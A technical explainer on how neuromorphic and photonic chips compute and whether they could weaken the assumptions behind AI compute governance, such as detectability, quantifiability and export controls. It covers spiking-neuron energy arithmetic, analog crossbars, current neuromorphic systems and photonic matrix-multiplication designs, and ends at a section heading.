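# Neuromorphic and Photonic Chips in AI Compute and Governance

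## What AI governance assumes about chips

Neuromorphic chips are organised partly like the brain. Their memory sits beside the processing units, which often communicate by spikes, brief all-or-nothing signals that a unit sends only when its internal value crosses a threshold. Photonic processors use light to perform part of a calculation, while optical links use it only to carry data between conventional chips. Chip makers pursue all three largely because conventional AI chips use a lot of electricity, much of it to move data.

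Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Compute governance means steering AI development through access to, and knowledge of, the hardware that supplies it. Export controls on AI chips are the best-known example. Such policies assume that advanced AI needs large numbers of a few kinds of digital chip, made by a few firms. A chip that did the same work on much less power, or that came from a different kind of factory, would weaken that assumption. Whether a particular chip does so is first a technical question, and the answer depends on what AI chips spend their time and energy doing.

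### Training, running and the multiply-accumulate

A language model consists mostly of its weights (or parameters), a very long list of numbers. In training, the developer feeds the model text and repeatedly adjusts the weights until its predictions improve. Running the model, or inference, uses the weights without changing them to produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimate that a single copy of the finished model needs perhaps a few dozen, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which makes the case for compute governance. But developers run many copies for many users, and inference takes the larger share of total computing. At Google, it accounted for 60% of the energy used for machine learning in 2019, 2020 and 2021.

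Training and running an AI model both rely on the same basic step, in which the chip multiplies an input by a weight and adds the product to a running sum. This step is called a multiply-accumulate, or MAC, and by convention it counts as two operations. Even specialists can miscount. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 2)* (2026), a paper on numerical methods, reports that an earlier draft counted some MACs as one operation and then divided by a chip's peak speed, which counted them as two. The same mistake can make a comparison between a new chip and an old one wrong by a factor of two.

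*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives a rule of thumb for whole models by counting MACs. Running a model takes about two operations per weight per token. Training takes six: two to make the prediction and four to work out how each weight should change. Meta trained the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴, operations. Each token the model produces takes about 140 billion operations. The rule leaves out the work of comparing each token with all the earlier ones, which becomes large in very long texts.

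Operations vary in size with bit length, the number of binary digits that a chip uses to hold each number. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory. At the 7-nanometre process node (a generation of chip manufacturing), a 32-bit multiplication takes about six times the energy of a 16-bit one, according to *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026). Bit length also affects headline speed. For a site with 40,000 of its Rubin GPUs, NVIDIA lists 160 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at 16 bits and 2,000 × 10¹⁸ at 4 bits when running models. That is 4 and 50 petaflops per GPU, a petaflop being 10¹⁵ operations per second. Because the listed speed of the same hardware can differ by a factor of 12.5, a speed figure means very little unless the bit length is given. Shorter numbers are also less accurate, so designers mix lengths. Google's AI chips, for example, multiply 16-bit numbers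 but keep the running sum in 32 bits, according to Jouppi's *Architectures for the AI Era* (2025).

### Why memory sits beside the processor

A GPU (graphics processing unit, the standard AI chip) is a package of several dies, or separate pieces of silicon cut from a wafer, though people speak of it as one chip. The NVIDIA Rubin package holds two logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and up to 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is a stack of memory dies with a very wide connection to the logic die beside it. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives figures of 2,048 pins and up to 16 dies per stack for HBM4, the newest generation.

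The logic dies have some memory, but far too little to hold a large language model. Llama 3's 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Cerebras and Groq tried to avoid external memory by filling very large chips with fast on-chip memory, but Ma and Patterson report that language models outgrew it and both companies later had to add external memory. The weights are therefore stored outside the logic dies, as close to them as the package allows.

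Placing components close together saves energy because a circuit must charge or discharge a wire to send a bit, and a longer wire holds more charge. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (Lee and Bruck, 2026) gives this energy as ½CV², where V is the voltage swing and C is the capacitance, which grows in proportion to the wire's length. Long wires also need repeaters to keep the signal clean, so the energy needed rises faster than the distance.

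The 7-nanometre figures in *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* show how lopsided the result is. The paper lists the energy of 64-bit memory reads, so dividing by four gives the energy needed to fetch one 16-bit weight. A femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules.

| Step | Energy (femtojoules) | Relative to one MAC |
|---|---|---|
| One MAC (16-bit multiplication, 32-bit addition) | 590 | 1 |
| Fetching a 16-bit weight from small on-chip memory | 1,900 | 3 |
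| Fetching it from HBM (second generation) | 87,500 | 150 |
| Fetching it from ordinary external memory | 325,000 | 550 |

Better manufacturing has not closed the gap. Lee and Bruck note that the energy of a 32-bit floating-point operation fell to about a third between the 45- and 7-nanometre nodes, while a read from ordinary external memory stayed at 1,300 picojoules. The latest HBM does not seem to solve the problem either. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) models HBM4 at 6.2 to 6.7 picojoules per bit in one voltage configuration. That is slightly more than the 5.5 picojoules per bit implied by the table's figure for second-generation HBM, though the two numbers come from different methods.

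All this comes with a large qualification that promoters of new hardware tend to omit. A chip can fetch a weight once and use it many times. If 150 tokens share one fetch from HBM, the fetch uses no more resources than the arithmetic. In training, and in reading a user's prompt, the chip processes many tokens together, so they share fetches automatically. Sharing is harder when the chip writes an answer, because each token has to wait for the one before. For a single user of Llama 3 on a Rubin GPU, reading 140 gigabytes of weights at the peak rate of 22 terabytes per second takes 6.4 milliseconds per token, while the arithmetic takes about 0.035 milliseconds. The operator would have to serve about 180 conversations at once for the two times to match. *All About Rooflines*, from How To Scale Your Model, gives a figure of about 300 for NVIDIA's older H100. Even then, each conversation has its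 own stored intermediate results, which other users cannot share. For this model and a text of 128,000 tokens, they take up 43 gigabytes, according to Patel and Singh (2026) in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*.

So a chip that eliminated data movement would help most with running models, especially for few users or long texts. It would help less with training, which is the main focus of compute governance.

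### The four properties

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. They rate compute high on four properties and rate no other input high on any of them.

Compute is detectable because large-scale AI needs large buildings that use a lot of power. The paper's example is a supercomputer of 20,000 H100 chips that Amazon announced, which draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding storage and cooling. Sites have grown since, and NVIDIA specifies 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt site. The paper concedes that an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and that a satellite image of a known data centre does not show what the chips inside are doing.

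Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. A cloud company can end a customer's access in the middle of a job. Nobody can withdraw access to a published algorithm, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried unsuccessfully to restrict the RSA encryption method. Heim, one of the paper's lead authors, says in *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, that cutting off a cloud customer is easy, but a government has a much harder time restricting the use of a chip that has already left the country.

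Quantifiability means that officials can count chips and look up their speed. Suppose an inspector knows only that a company has those 20,000 H100s. Each can perform 990 × 10¹² operations per second at 16 bits, and the paper assumes that training achieves 30% of that. The paper also cites an estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At the assumed rate, the company's chips would take about 39 days to do the same training. The inspector can therefore estimate what the company could have trained, and by when, without seeing its code.

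The last property is a concentrated supply chain. NVIDIA designed over 90% of data-centre GPUs when the paper appeared, and the most advanced chips depended on one main manufacturer and one maker of the necessary lithography machines. Patel and Singh cite a projection that gives NVIDIA 70–75% of the market for AI accelerators through the decade. That projection covers all AI accelerators, not only GPUs, so the lower figure is not evidence of a decline. Google and Amazon now design their own accelerators, but a government that wants to influence supply still needs to deal with only a few firms.

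### What the paper says about change

Sastry and colleagues write that compute governance works best when a given level of ability takes a lot of compute, when compute is expensive, and when using a lot of it requires a big data centre. They do not treat these conditions as permanent, and all three are slowly weakening. Better algorithms reach the same performance with fewer operations, operations get cheaper each year, and developers may learn to split one training run across several sites.

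They answer by distinguishing a fixed level of ability from the frontier. Matching last year's best model gets cheaper, but building the current best model gets more expensive because the leading developers spend their savings on scale. The history they cite supports this. Training compute for notable models doubled about every six months, while the number of operations a dollar could buy took two years or more to double, and developers made up the difference by buying more chips. Heim is less optimistic about the long run. In the interview, he expects compute governance to help for years but not permanently, and he and the interviewer go on to discuss what should replace it.

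The paper discusses new kinds of chip in one footnote. It describes neuromorphic chips as mainly useful for running models and likely to need the existing silicon supply chain in the short term, and it calls optical computing mostly speculative. It concludes that new hardware might improve efficiency but would not remove the need for compute. These are reasonable guesses, and Patel and Singh's 2026 review still finds neither technology ready for production at frontier scale, but the footnote offers no data or citation for either claim. The paper's wider argument also has a gap concerning new hardware. If everyone buys a more efficient chip from the same few suppliers, the leaders stay ahead and governments keep control of supply, but if the chip comes from elsewhere, governments lose that control and the leaders' spending does not restore it. The paper does advise regulators to review the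 list of controlled technologies at least once a year.

### Where a different kind of chip could matter

A digital chip stores a number as bits, each either 0 or 1, so a small disturbance in a voltage doesn't change the number. An analog circuit represents the number with a physical quantity, such as a current or the brightness of a beam. Currents that meet in a wire add together, so the addition in a MAC takes almost no extra circuitry or energy. However, noise directly affects the result, and the converters that turn digital numbers into analog signals and back take energy and space. Neuromorphic chips come in both analog and digital forms. Photonic processors mostly calculate in analog, while optical links carry ordinary digital data.

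Neuromorphic chips could make AI compute harder to detect. If they need far less power for the same work, a site that trains a large model might no longer stand out. The saving is not certain, however. *Memory Wall is not gone* (2026) argues that digital neuromorphic designs have replaced the old memory problem with a new one, because on-chip storage takes up area, and its denser forms can use 10 to 100 times the energy per access of small ones. Compute could also become harder to quantify, a less obvious problem that may matter more. If a unit works only when a spike arrives, it is unclear what an inspector should count as an operation.

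Photonic processors also pose a counting problem, because the precision of a beam of light depends on noise and it is unclear what bit length a rule should assign to it. It is also unclear whether a firm could make these processors without the handful of companies that the chip supply chain now depends on, since the converters and memory around them might still have to come from those companies.

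Optical links leave the arithmetic to conventional chips, so they don't change the number of operations. Google already connects racks of its AI chips through optical switches, as Jouppi describes. Optical links could weaken the assumption that a large cluster occupies a conspicuous building, if better links let a developer spread the cluster over several modest, inconspicuous sites.

Excludability looks the safest of the four assumptions, since all of these devices are physical objects that somebody holds. It would become doubtful if chips that could run strong models became cheap enough to put in ordinary products, where no cloud company could control access to them.

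Some questions about a new chip depend on the answers to others, so an analyst can take them in order. The first is what the chip computes, followed by whether the performance claim holds up and whether the chip can run or train large models. The analyst can then consider manufacture, export controls and how to verify the chip's use. The last step is to estimate when the chip could matter, because that depends on all the other answers.

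## How to tell what a neuromorphic chip computes

The word "neuromorphic" means that a chip's design was inspired by the brain, and it reveals little about the chip's arithmetic. Intel uses it for Hala Point, a research machine with 1.15 billion artificial neurons. It also applies to a flexible printed sheet of 100 artificial synapses that dissolves after use (Uko, 2026, *Brain-like synapse chip computes at 'lightning speed', dissolves in mins*). Live Science's *New AI chip mimics the human brain's capacity for split-second motor control* describes a third device, modelled on the cerebellum, which ignores routine signals and responds only to unexpected ones. A single rule or forecast for "neuromorphic chips" is unlikely to suit all three.

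A better way to classify these chips is by whether they use spikes, whether they are analog or digital, and whether they can learn (change their own weights) while in use. These properties are largely independent. Spikes and analog signals raise the counting problems already described, and a chip that learns may end up with different weights from the ones its developer tested.

### The spiking neuron, step by step

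A unit in an ordinary neural network runs its MACs once and passes on the total as a number. A spiking neuron instead works through a series of time steps and keeps a running value, V, known as its membrane potential. The usual model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

V[t+1] = βV[t] + Σ w·s[t]

Here s is 1 if an input spiked at step t and 0 otherwise, and w is the weight of that input's connection. The leak, β, is the fraction of V, between 0 and 1, that carries over from one step to the next. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and resets, usually by subtracting the threshold from V. *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs and SNNs* (Kranzlmüller, Esser and Kutyniok, 2026) uses nearly this form of the model, with a constant added for each neuron.

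Suppose β is 0.9, the threshold is 1, and the neuron has two inputs with weights of 0.5 and 0.4. Both inputs spike in the first step, so V rises to 0.9, which is below the threshold. Nothing arrives in the second step, and V leaks down to 0.81. In the third step the second input spikes again and V reaches 0.729 + 0.4 = 1.129. The neuron fires, which subtracts the threshold from V and leaves 0.129. If that last spike had come two steps later, V would have reached only 0.99 and the neuron would not have fired. The timing of spikes, as well as their number, therefore carries information.

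Because s is always 0 or 1, the chip never has to multiply an input by a weight. It adds the weight if a spike arrives and adds nothing otherwise. The leak does need a multiplication, but only one per neuron per step, however many inputs the neuron has.

### When sparsity saves work

An ordinary neuron with 1,000 inputs performs 1,000 multiply-accumulate operations (MACs). If 5% of a spiking neuron's 1,000 inputs fire at each step, and it runs for 4 steps, it performs 1,000 × 0.05 × 4 = 200 additions. If 30% fire at each step over 8 steps, it performs 2,400. So the spiking neuron performs fewer operations only if its inputs spike less than once each on average over the whole run.

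Energy estimates tend to favour spiking networks more than this. The standard method, which *The Dormant Spiking Neuron* (2026) still uses, multiplies the number of operations by energy figures for an old 45-nanometre process: 4.6 picojoules for a MAC and 0.9 for an addition. On those figures, the 200 additions take 180 picojoules against 4,600 for the ordinary neuron, a 26-fold saving. But the 2,400 additions also appear to save energy, at 2,160 picojoules. With this method, a spiking network can do up to five times as many operations as an ordinary one and still appear to use less energy.

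That comparison is unfair because it gives the ordinary network 32-bit numbers and makes it multiply every input, even the zeros. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) sets up a closer match. Over T steps, a neuron can spike anywhere from 0 to T times, so it has T + 1 possible outputs. An ordinary network can represent the same range with log₂(T + 1) bits, rounded up, so 4 steps correspond to 3 bits and 8 steps to 4 bits. An earlier paper, *Is Conventional SNN Really Efficient?* (2023), equated T steps with T bits, which gives the ordinary network longer numbers and so makes the spiking network look better by comparison.

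The ordinary network can also skip zeros. If 80% of its inputs are zero, the neuron with 1,000 inputs performs 200 short MACs, compared with 200 additions in the 5% example. The spiking version can't make fewer than 200 additions in this scheme, because each of the 200 non-zero inputs has to spike at least once. Its only remaining advantage is that it uses additions instead of very short multiplications.

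Arithmetic also accounts for only a small part of the total energy. Yan and colleagues estimate that an addition uses 0.054 picojoules and that delivering one spike to a neighbouring core uses 3 picojoules, the latter derived from Intel's first Loihi chip. Each spike needs its own routing information, so moving it takes about 12 times as much energy as moving one bit in a dense, steady stream. On these assumptions, a spiking network that runs for five steps with 4-bit weights uses less energy than an equivalent non-spiking network only if fewer than 5.7% of inputs fire per step. When they vary each energy estimate by 50% in either direction, this threshold ranges from 3.4% to 10.8%, mostly because of the energy needed to move data.

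Real spiking networks run close to the break-even point for energy, and often use more than their ordinary counterparts. Yan and colleagues tested VGG16, an image-recognition network, on a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and measured firing rates of 5.5% over three timesteps and 7.1% over five. By their energy model, the spiking version used 1% less energy than the ordinary one at three timesteps and 41% more at five. On a harder set with 100 classes, it used more energy at every setting. *All in one timestep* (2025) likewise reports that on digital chips the gain comes mainly from skipping work, not from replacing MACs with additions. It cites an estimate that the additions account for about 1% of a spiking VGG16's energy.

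There is still a reasonable case for spikes. If sending spikes took no more energy per bit than sending a dense stream, the spiking version would win in all 12 of the VGG16 configurations that Yan and colleagues tested, but at 12 times the energy it wins in only one. A different code, in which the timing of a single spike carries each non-zero value, also helps, and with it the spiking version wins in seven of the 12. Kranzlmüller and colleagues reach a more favourable result by comparing networks of equal theoretical capacity, measured by how many regions a network can divide its possible inputs into. They find that spiking networks win once they are wide or sparse enough. But this result rests on upper bounds, and in their own trials with random networks, the number of regions grew faster with width in the ordinary network than in the spiking one.

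Sparsity also depends on the task. In *The Sparsity Ceiling*, Wang (2026) changed only the type of neuron in a network and then pushed the firing rate down. A spiking image network reached a firing rate of 5% without losing accuracy compared with an unconstrained spiking network, but its accuracy was 76.6%, while the ordinary network's was 88.1%. The total number of operations did not fall, because the network processed the full image at each of ten steps. Wang still estimates a fivefold energy saving, essentially all of it from the assumption that an addition takes a fifth of the energy of a MAC. A recurrent language network, which must hold its memory of the text in its spikes, could not go below a firing rate of about 50%.

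Spikes save work when the input is mostly silent, as with a camera that reports only changed pixels, and when the chip needs few time steps and uses little energy to move spikes. An analyst can infer almost nothing from a firing rate without also knowing the number of time steps.

### Analog arithmetic, noise and drift

A digital spiking chip stores V as a binary number and can repeat a calculation exactly. In a mixed-signal chip, V is a voltage in a small circuit and the leak is an actual loss of charge, so the circuit's physics replaces the arithmetic a digital chip would do. Digital wires carry the spikes between neurons. Manufacturing makes each circuit slightly different, so each chip needs calibration, and a network tuned on one chip may behave slightly differently on another.

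Resistive-memory crossbars use physics for the weighted sum itself. They are a form of in-memory computing, which means doing arithmetic inside the memory array that holds the weights. A crossbar is a grid of wires with a programmable resistor at every crossing. Each resistor stores a weight as its conductance, G, a measure of how easily current passes through it. The chip applies the inputs as voltages to the rows (V now stands for an input voltage, not the membrane potential). By Ohm's law each resistor passes a current of G times V, and the currents in a column add together:

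I = ΣG·V

For example, voltages of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 volts across conductances of 10, 20 and 5 microsiemens produce currents of 2, 2 and 0 microamps, which add up to 4 microamps in the column. A grid of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns performs a million MACs at once without moving any weights. Conductance can't be negative, so designers usually give each weight two resistors and subtract one current from the other. Most designs also need converters at the edges of the grid, which reduce the saving. A crossbar can work with or without spikes.

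Every resistor differs slightly from its intended value. Random errors partly cancel, which limits the damage. If 100 resistors contribute equally to a column and each is off by about 5%, the total is off by only about 0.5%. Drift is harder to deal with. In phase-change memory, a common type of resistive memory, conductance falls steadily after programming, and engineers usually model it as a power of the time elapsed. With an exponent of −0.05, a device loses about 11% of its conductance between one second and ten seconds after programming, and another 11% of what is left by 100 seconds. Devices drift differently, so a single correction isn't enough, and the operator has to rewrite the weights from time to time or train the network to tolerate the errors.

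Some researchers try to make use of drift. Maier (2026), in *Turning a Flaw into Feature*, describes a phase-change chip that uses drift in solving the equations for a model of the brain's folded surface. Chik (2026), in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*, reports on what appears to be the same chip, from Peking University. The 478-fold figure applies to that specialised task and doesn't show how well the chip would run a language model.

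### Where the weights come from

Developers normally train a spiking network on conventional computers and then load the weights onto the chip. Training calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error. The spiking threshold interferes with this calculation. A small change in V usually doesn't affect whether the neuron fires, so the slope that the calculation needs is zero almost everywhere.

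Surrogate gradients get around this by using the hard threshold to make predictions but replacing it with a smooth curve to calculate corrections. The method works well enough to be standard, but a neuron far below the threshold may get little or no correction, and *The Dormant Spiking Neuron* finds 44% of neurons in one network at or below zero. Training is also slow because the program has to track every neuron through every time step. Wang's recurrent spiking language network took about six times as long to train on a GPU as its ordinary counterpart.

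Conversion avoids the problem because the developer trains an ordinary network and then replaces its units with spiking neurons. In a neuron with no leak, an input with weight w that spikes k times over the run adds w·k in total. The neuron subtracts its threshold, θ, each time it fires, so after n spikes it has Σw·k − θn left. If that remainder is at least zero and less than θ, n equals the ordinary weighted sum, Σw·k, divided by θ and rounded down. Yan and colleagues prove this for neurons whose total input at each step is never negative and never reaches the threshold.

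More steps make the rounding finer. In a test on photographs from ten classes, the converted network classified 82% correctly with three steps and 93% with six. Its estimated energy use rose from about the same as its ordinary counterpart's to 1.8 times as much.

Both methods need an error calculation that covers the whole network. A local rule uses only the information available at a single connection, which makes it much better suited to learning on the chip. The best-known local rule is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. If the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, their connection gets stronger, and if it fires just after, the connection gets weaker. The change is largest when the two spikes are close together and shrinks roughly exponentially as the gap grows. The chip can apply this rule during use without a stored dataset. But the rule depends on spike timing and not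 on whether the network's answer was right, so on its own it is a weak way to train a deep network for a particular task.

*Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) argues that neuromorphic systems undermine audits because their weights keep changing. This is a fair concern about chips that learn, but the paper extends it to neuromorphic hardware in general. IBM's NorthPole, one of the paper's main examples, runs ordinary networks with fixed weights that a developer trained elsewhere. Even a chip that can learn may run with learning switched off, so an auditor has to check the setting as well as the hardware.

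### The main designs and their status

| Design | Spikes? | Arithmetic | Can it learn on the chip? | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Loihi 2 and Hala Point | Yes | Digital | Yes | Research |
| SpiNNaker2 | Usually, in software | Digital | Yes, in software | Research systems, with a company selling the technology |
| BrainScaleS-2 | Yes | Mixed-signal | Yes | Remote access for researchers |
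| IBM NorthPole | No | Digital | No | Prototype |
| Resistive-memory crossbars | Optional | Analog | In some designs | Mostly research |
| Unconventional AI's oscillators | No | Analog (planned) | Unknown | Software simulation |

Intel's Loihi 2, released in 2021, holds up to a million neurons spread over many small cores, each with its own memory. Its spikes can carry whole numbers, not just a 1, which makes the chip more flexible but requires the multiplication that simple spikes avoid. Hala Point joins 1,152 of these chips in a box the size of a microwave oven. It has 128 billion synapses and draws at most 2,600 watts, according to Intel's announcement, which wallstreet-online reposted as *Intel Builds World’s Largest Neuromorphic System to Enable More Sustainable AI*.

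In that announcement, Intel said it hoped to turn its research prototypes into commercial products "over the coming years". Its neuromorphic computing page still featured Loihi 2 in July 2026. *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in December that he wanted to spend the next 10 to 15 years building a new chip architecture, possibly a neuromorphic one. That timetable doesn't suggest a large neuromorphic product is close.

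SpiNNaker2, from the Technical University of Dresden, is also digital, but it simulates the neurons in software on conventional processor cores, five million of them in the full system. Its owner can therefore change the neuron model, the learning rule or even the type of network by loading another program, so an analyst would need to know what software is running as well as what the chip is. Smolaks (2025), in *Emerging tech*, an overview for the data-centre research firm Uptime Institute, reports that the spin-off SpiNNcloud has announced a further chip, SpiNNext. Leipzig University is to use it to simulate 10.5 billion neurons.

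BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg University, is the main mixed-signal example. According to Smolaks, it has 512 neurons and about 130,000 synapses and draws 1 watt. Researchers have been able to use it remotely since 2022. It is a tool for experiments, too small to compete with the chips that train large models.

IBM's TrueNorth chip, launched in 2014, simulated a million spiking neurons. NorthPole, which followed in 2023, still places memory beside the logic but runs conventional neural networks with low-precision numbers instead of spikes. An inspector could count its MACs and state their bit length just as for a GPU, so the "brain-inspired" label makes little difference to its governance. Smolaks wrote in October 2025 that IBM had no plans to sell NorthPole.

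China has a machine on the scale of Hala Point. Darwin Monkey, which dates from 2025, uses domestically designed Darwin 3 chips, has a billion neurons and 100 billion synapses, and draws 2 kilowatts. Smolaks notes that it has run DeepSeek's language models in demonstrations, but this does not show that it can run them competitively.

The products customers can buy are much smaller. BrainChip of Australia began taking orders for its Akida processor in 2022, and the Dutch firm Innatera launched Pulsar, a microcontroller for sensor data, in 2025. Smolaks lists both but describes all neuromorphic chips as being at the prototype and demonstration stage, which seems too sweeping given these two products.

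POLYN, an analog start-up, turns a trained network directly into a circuit with no clock and no converters. Its first chip detects whether someone is speaking and uses about 34 microwatts, according to the company statement in *POLYN Technology Announces First Silicon-Implemented NASP Chip* (Oliver, 2025). Such a circuit can be extremely efficient because it does one small job.

The best-funded newcomer, Unconventional AI, aims much higher, at a thousandfold gain in efficiency within five years, according to Krishnamoorthy's slide presentation *The next substrate for intelligence*. A Korean newspaper profile, *80년 컴퓨팅의 규칙을 깨다* (최, 2026), reports that the company started in September 2025 and raised $475 million within about two months, at a valuation of $4.5 billion. Its founder, Naveen Rao, argues that natural learning systems use the physics of their material directly instead of simulating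 it with numbers. Smolaks reports that Rain AI, a neuromorphic start-up, failed in 2025 before it delivered any hardware, despite investment from Sam Altman and a $51 million purchase commitment from OpenAI.

Unconventional AI released its first model, an image generator, in June 2026. As the company explains in *Un-0*, the model starts a population of oscillators at random points in their cycles. Each oscillator then speeds up or slows down depending on how far out of step it is with the others, and a decoder turns the resulting pattern into a picture. Training sets the strengths of the links between oscillators, which serve as the model's weights.

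The Next Web reports that the results are comparable to those of Stable Diffusion, a well-known image generator, but the released versions produce images of only 32 by 32 and 64 by 64 pixels. It adds that the model runs in a software simulation because the hardware doesn't exist yet. An inspector could count the simulation's operations in the usual way, but on a physical oscillator chip the central calculation would have no MACs or spikes to count.

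## How to tell what a photonic processor computes

Photonic processors are easier to classify than neuromorphic chips because nearly all of them multiply a vector (a list of inputs) by a matrix (a table of weights). With N inputs and N outputs, the matrix has N² weights, and one pass of light performs N² multiply-accumulate operations (MACs). An analyst can count these operations, but it is harder to find out how precise they are and how much electronic work supports them. The electronics usually use most of the energy.

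In *The physics of optical computing* (2023), McMahon expects any advantage of optical computing to come mainly from light's very large bandwidth, the number of beams that can work side by side, and how little energy light loses as it travels. The speed of light contributes little. McMahon notes that signals already travel at about a fifth of the speed of light in the wires of an ordinary chip, and at about two fifths in a silicon waveguide (a channel that carries light across a chip).

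### One interferometer

Many designs multiply with a Mach-Zehnder interferometer. A splitter divides the incoming light equally between two arms. A phase shifter, often a small heater, delays the light in one arm by a fraction of a wavelength. The two waves meet in a second splitter, where they reinforce if their crests line up and cancel if crests meet troughs. For a phase shift of φ, one output receives cos²(φ/2) of the power and the other receives the rest. At 60° the split is 75% to 25%, and at 180° all the light leaves by the other output.

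The wave's amplitude, or height, represents the number, and power is the square of amplitude. The amplitude at the first output is therefore cos(φ/2) times the input amplitude, so setting φ to 120° gives a weight of 0.5. A wave that lags by half a wavelength represents a negative number.

A photodetector turns light into a current proportional to its power, so amplitudes of 0.5 and −0.5 give the same reading. To recover the sign, the chip can mix the output with a reference beam in another splitter that has a detector at each of its two outputs. If the two amplitudes are y and r, the detectors receive ½(y + r)² and ½(y − r)². Subtracting the second from the first gives 2yr, which has the same sign as y when r is positive.

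### Any matrix from a mesh

One interferometer mixes two channels. Larger matrices need a mesh of them, and singular value decomposition gives the settings. This is a standard piece of algebra that rewrites any matrix W as a product of three simpler ones:

W = UΣV†

When their entries are real numbers, V† and U act like rotations, moving light between channels without changing the total power. Σ scales each channel separately. An ideal interferometer performs a rotation on two channels, and a triangular or rectangular mesh of them can perform any rotation of N channels. *Photonic Neural Networks and Optics-informed Deep Learning Fundamentals* (2023) credits the triangular layout to Reck and the rectangular one to Clements. The light passes through the mesh for V†, then a column of interferometers that dim each channel by a set amount, then the mesh for U.

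Suppose a processor multiplies the input (1, 0) by a matrix with rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). The first mesh rotates the input by 45° to (0.71, −0.71). The middle column leaves the first channel alone and halves the second, giving (0.71, −0.35). The last mesh rotates this back to (0.75, 0.25), which is the correct product.

A mesh without amplifiers can't produce more light than it receives, so it can only apply matrices whose largest scaling factor in Σ is at most 1, as *Complexity-energy trade-off in programmable unitary interferometers* (2025) states. The designer can work around this limit by scaling the whole matrix down and scaling the result back up in electronics, but the weaker signal is closer to the noise.

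Each of the two rotations takes N(N − 1)/2 interferometers and the middle column takes N, for a total of N². A 64 × 64 matrix needs 4,096. *Integrated Photonic Neuromorphic Computing*, by Farmakidis, Dong and Bhaskaran, reports that the first integrated demonstration for deep learning used 56 interferometers for the equivalent of a 4 × 4 matrix. *Deep Learning with Coherent Nanophotonic Circuits* (2016) describes that demonstration.

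Loss is a worse problem than the component count. Light in such a mesh crosses roughly 2N interferometers one after another. If each one passes on 99% of the light, about 28% gets through when N is 64, and only two parts in a billion get through when N is 1,000.

### Microrings and wavelengths

A microring weight bank gives each input its own wavelength of light. Each ring is a tiny loop of waveguide beside a straight one, and light crosses into the loop if its wavelength fits a whole number of times around it. Slight heating of the ring changes the fit, which changes the weight, the fraction of that wavelength's light that reaches the output. All the wavelengths then fall on one photodetector, which adds their powers. For example, inputs of 0.8 and 0.5 with weights of 0.5 and 0.2 produce 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5.

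Unlike a mesh, the chip doesn't have to keep the waves in step, because the detector does the adding. But a ring that filters sharply is also sensitive to temperature and tiny manufacturing errors, so the chip has to keep tracking and correcting it. The number of inputs is also limited. Farmakidis and colleagues estimate a ceiling of about 800 inputs per output, multiplying 100 wavelengths by four modes (beam shapes) and two polarisations. They call the estimate rudimentary, but it is far below the width of a large language model.

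In other designs, each wavelength carries a separate input vector through the same weights, so eight wavelengths give eight matrix-vector multiplications per pass. *Rethinking KV Caching for LLM Decode* (Bagchi, Pietrak and colleagues, 2026) gives the peak speed of such a device as 2 × (number of wavelengths) × N² × (vectors per second on each wavelength). With N = 2,048 and 8 billion vectors per second, that comes to 67 petaflops on one wavelength and 537 on eight. The weights and the optics that hold them are the same in both cases, so working out a photonic processor's speed requires knowing how many wavelengths its lasers and detectors support.

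### Free space and metasurfaces

Light does not need a waveguide. In a free-space processor it crosses open air between lenses, which gives the designer a third dimension to work in. Bagchi and colleagues, some of whom work for the optical-computing firm Lumai, describe one version in detail:

1. Converters and modulators write each input onto its own beam.
2. Optics spread each beam along one row of a spatial light modulator, a panel of tiny controllable mirrors or pixels. Each pixel holds one weight and changes the light that hits it accordingly.
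3. A cylindrical lens gathers the light from each column, which adds up the products.
4. Detectors, amplifiers and converters turn the N sums back into digital numbers.

Commercial modulators have about 10 million pixels, and each beam crosses only a few components, no matter how large N is. But changing the weights is slow. McMahon puts the update time of liquid-crystal modulators at around a millisecond, long enough for a 10-gigahertz input stage to send 10 million vectors.

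A metasurface is a flat surface with a pattern of structures smaller than the wavelength of light, and the pattern holds the weights. McMahon expects a surface of about 100 square centimetres to hold more than a billion weights. Manufacturing fixes the weights, so a new version of the model would need a new surface. It is hard to build a large matrix whose values someone can choose and later change, but a large fixed matrix is not hard to get. For example, shining light through white paint multiplies a vector by a random matrix with more than a million rows and columns.

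Hamerly, Bernstein and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication*, avoid slow modulators by sending the weights as light too. They use the two-detector trick described above, but replace the reference beam with a weight, so the difference between the detectors is proportional to input times weight. Pulses arrive one after another, and the sum accumulates as charge at the detector. The weights can change with every pulse, which in principle suits training as well as inference. The drawback is that the system must generate a pulse for every weight.

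### What light does badly

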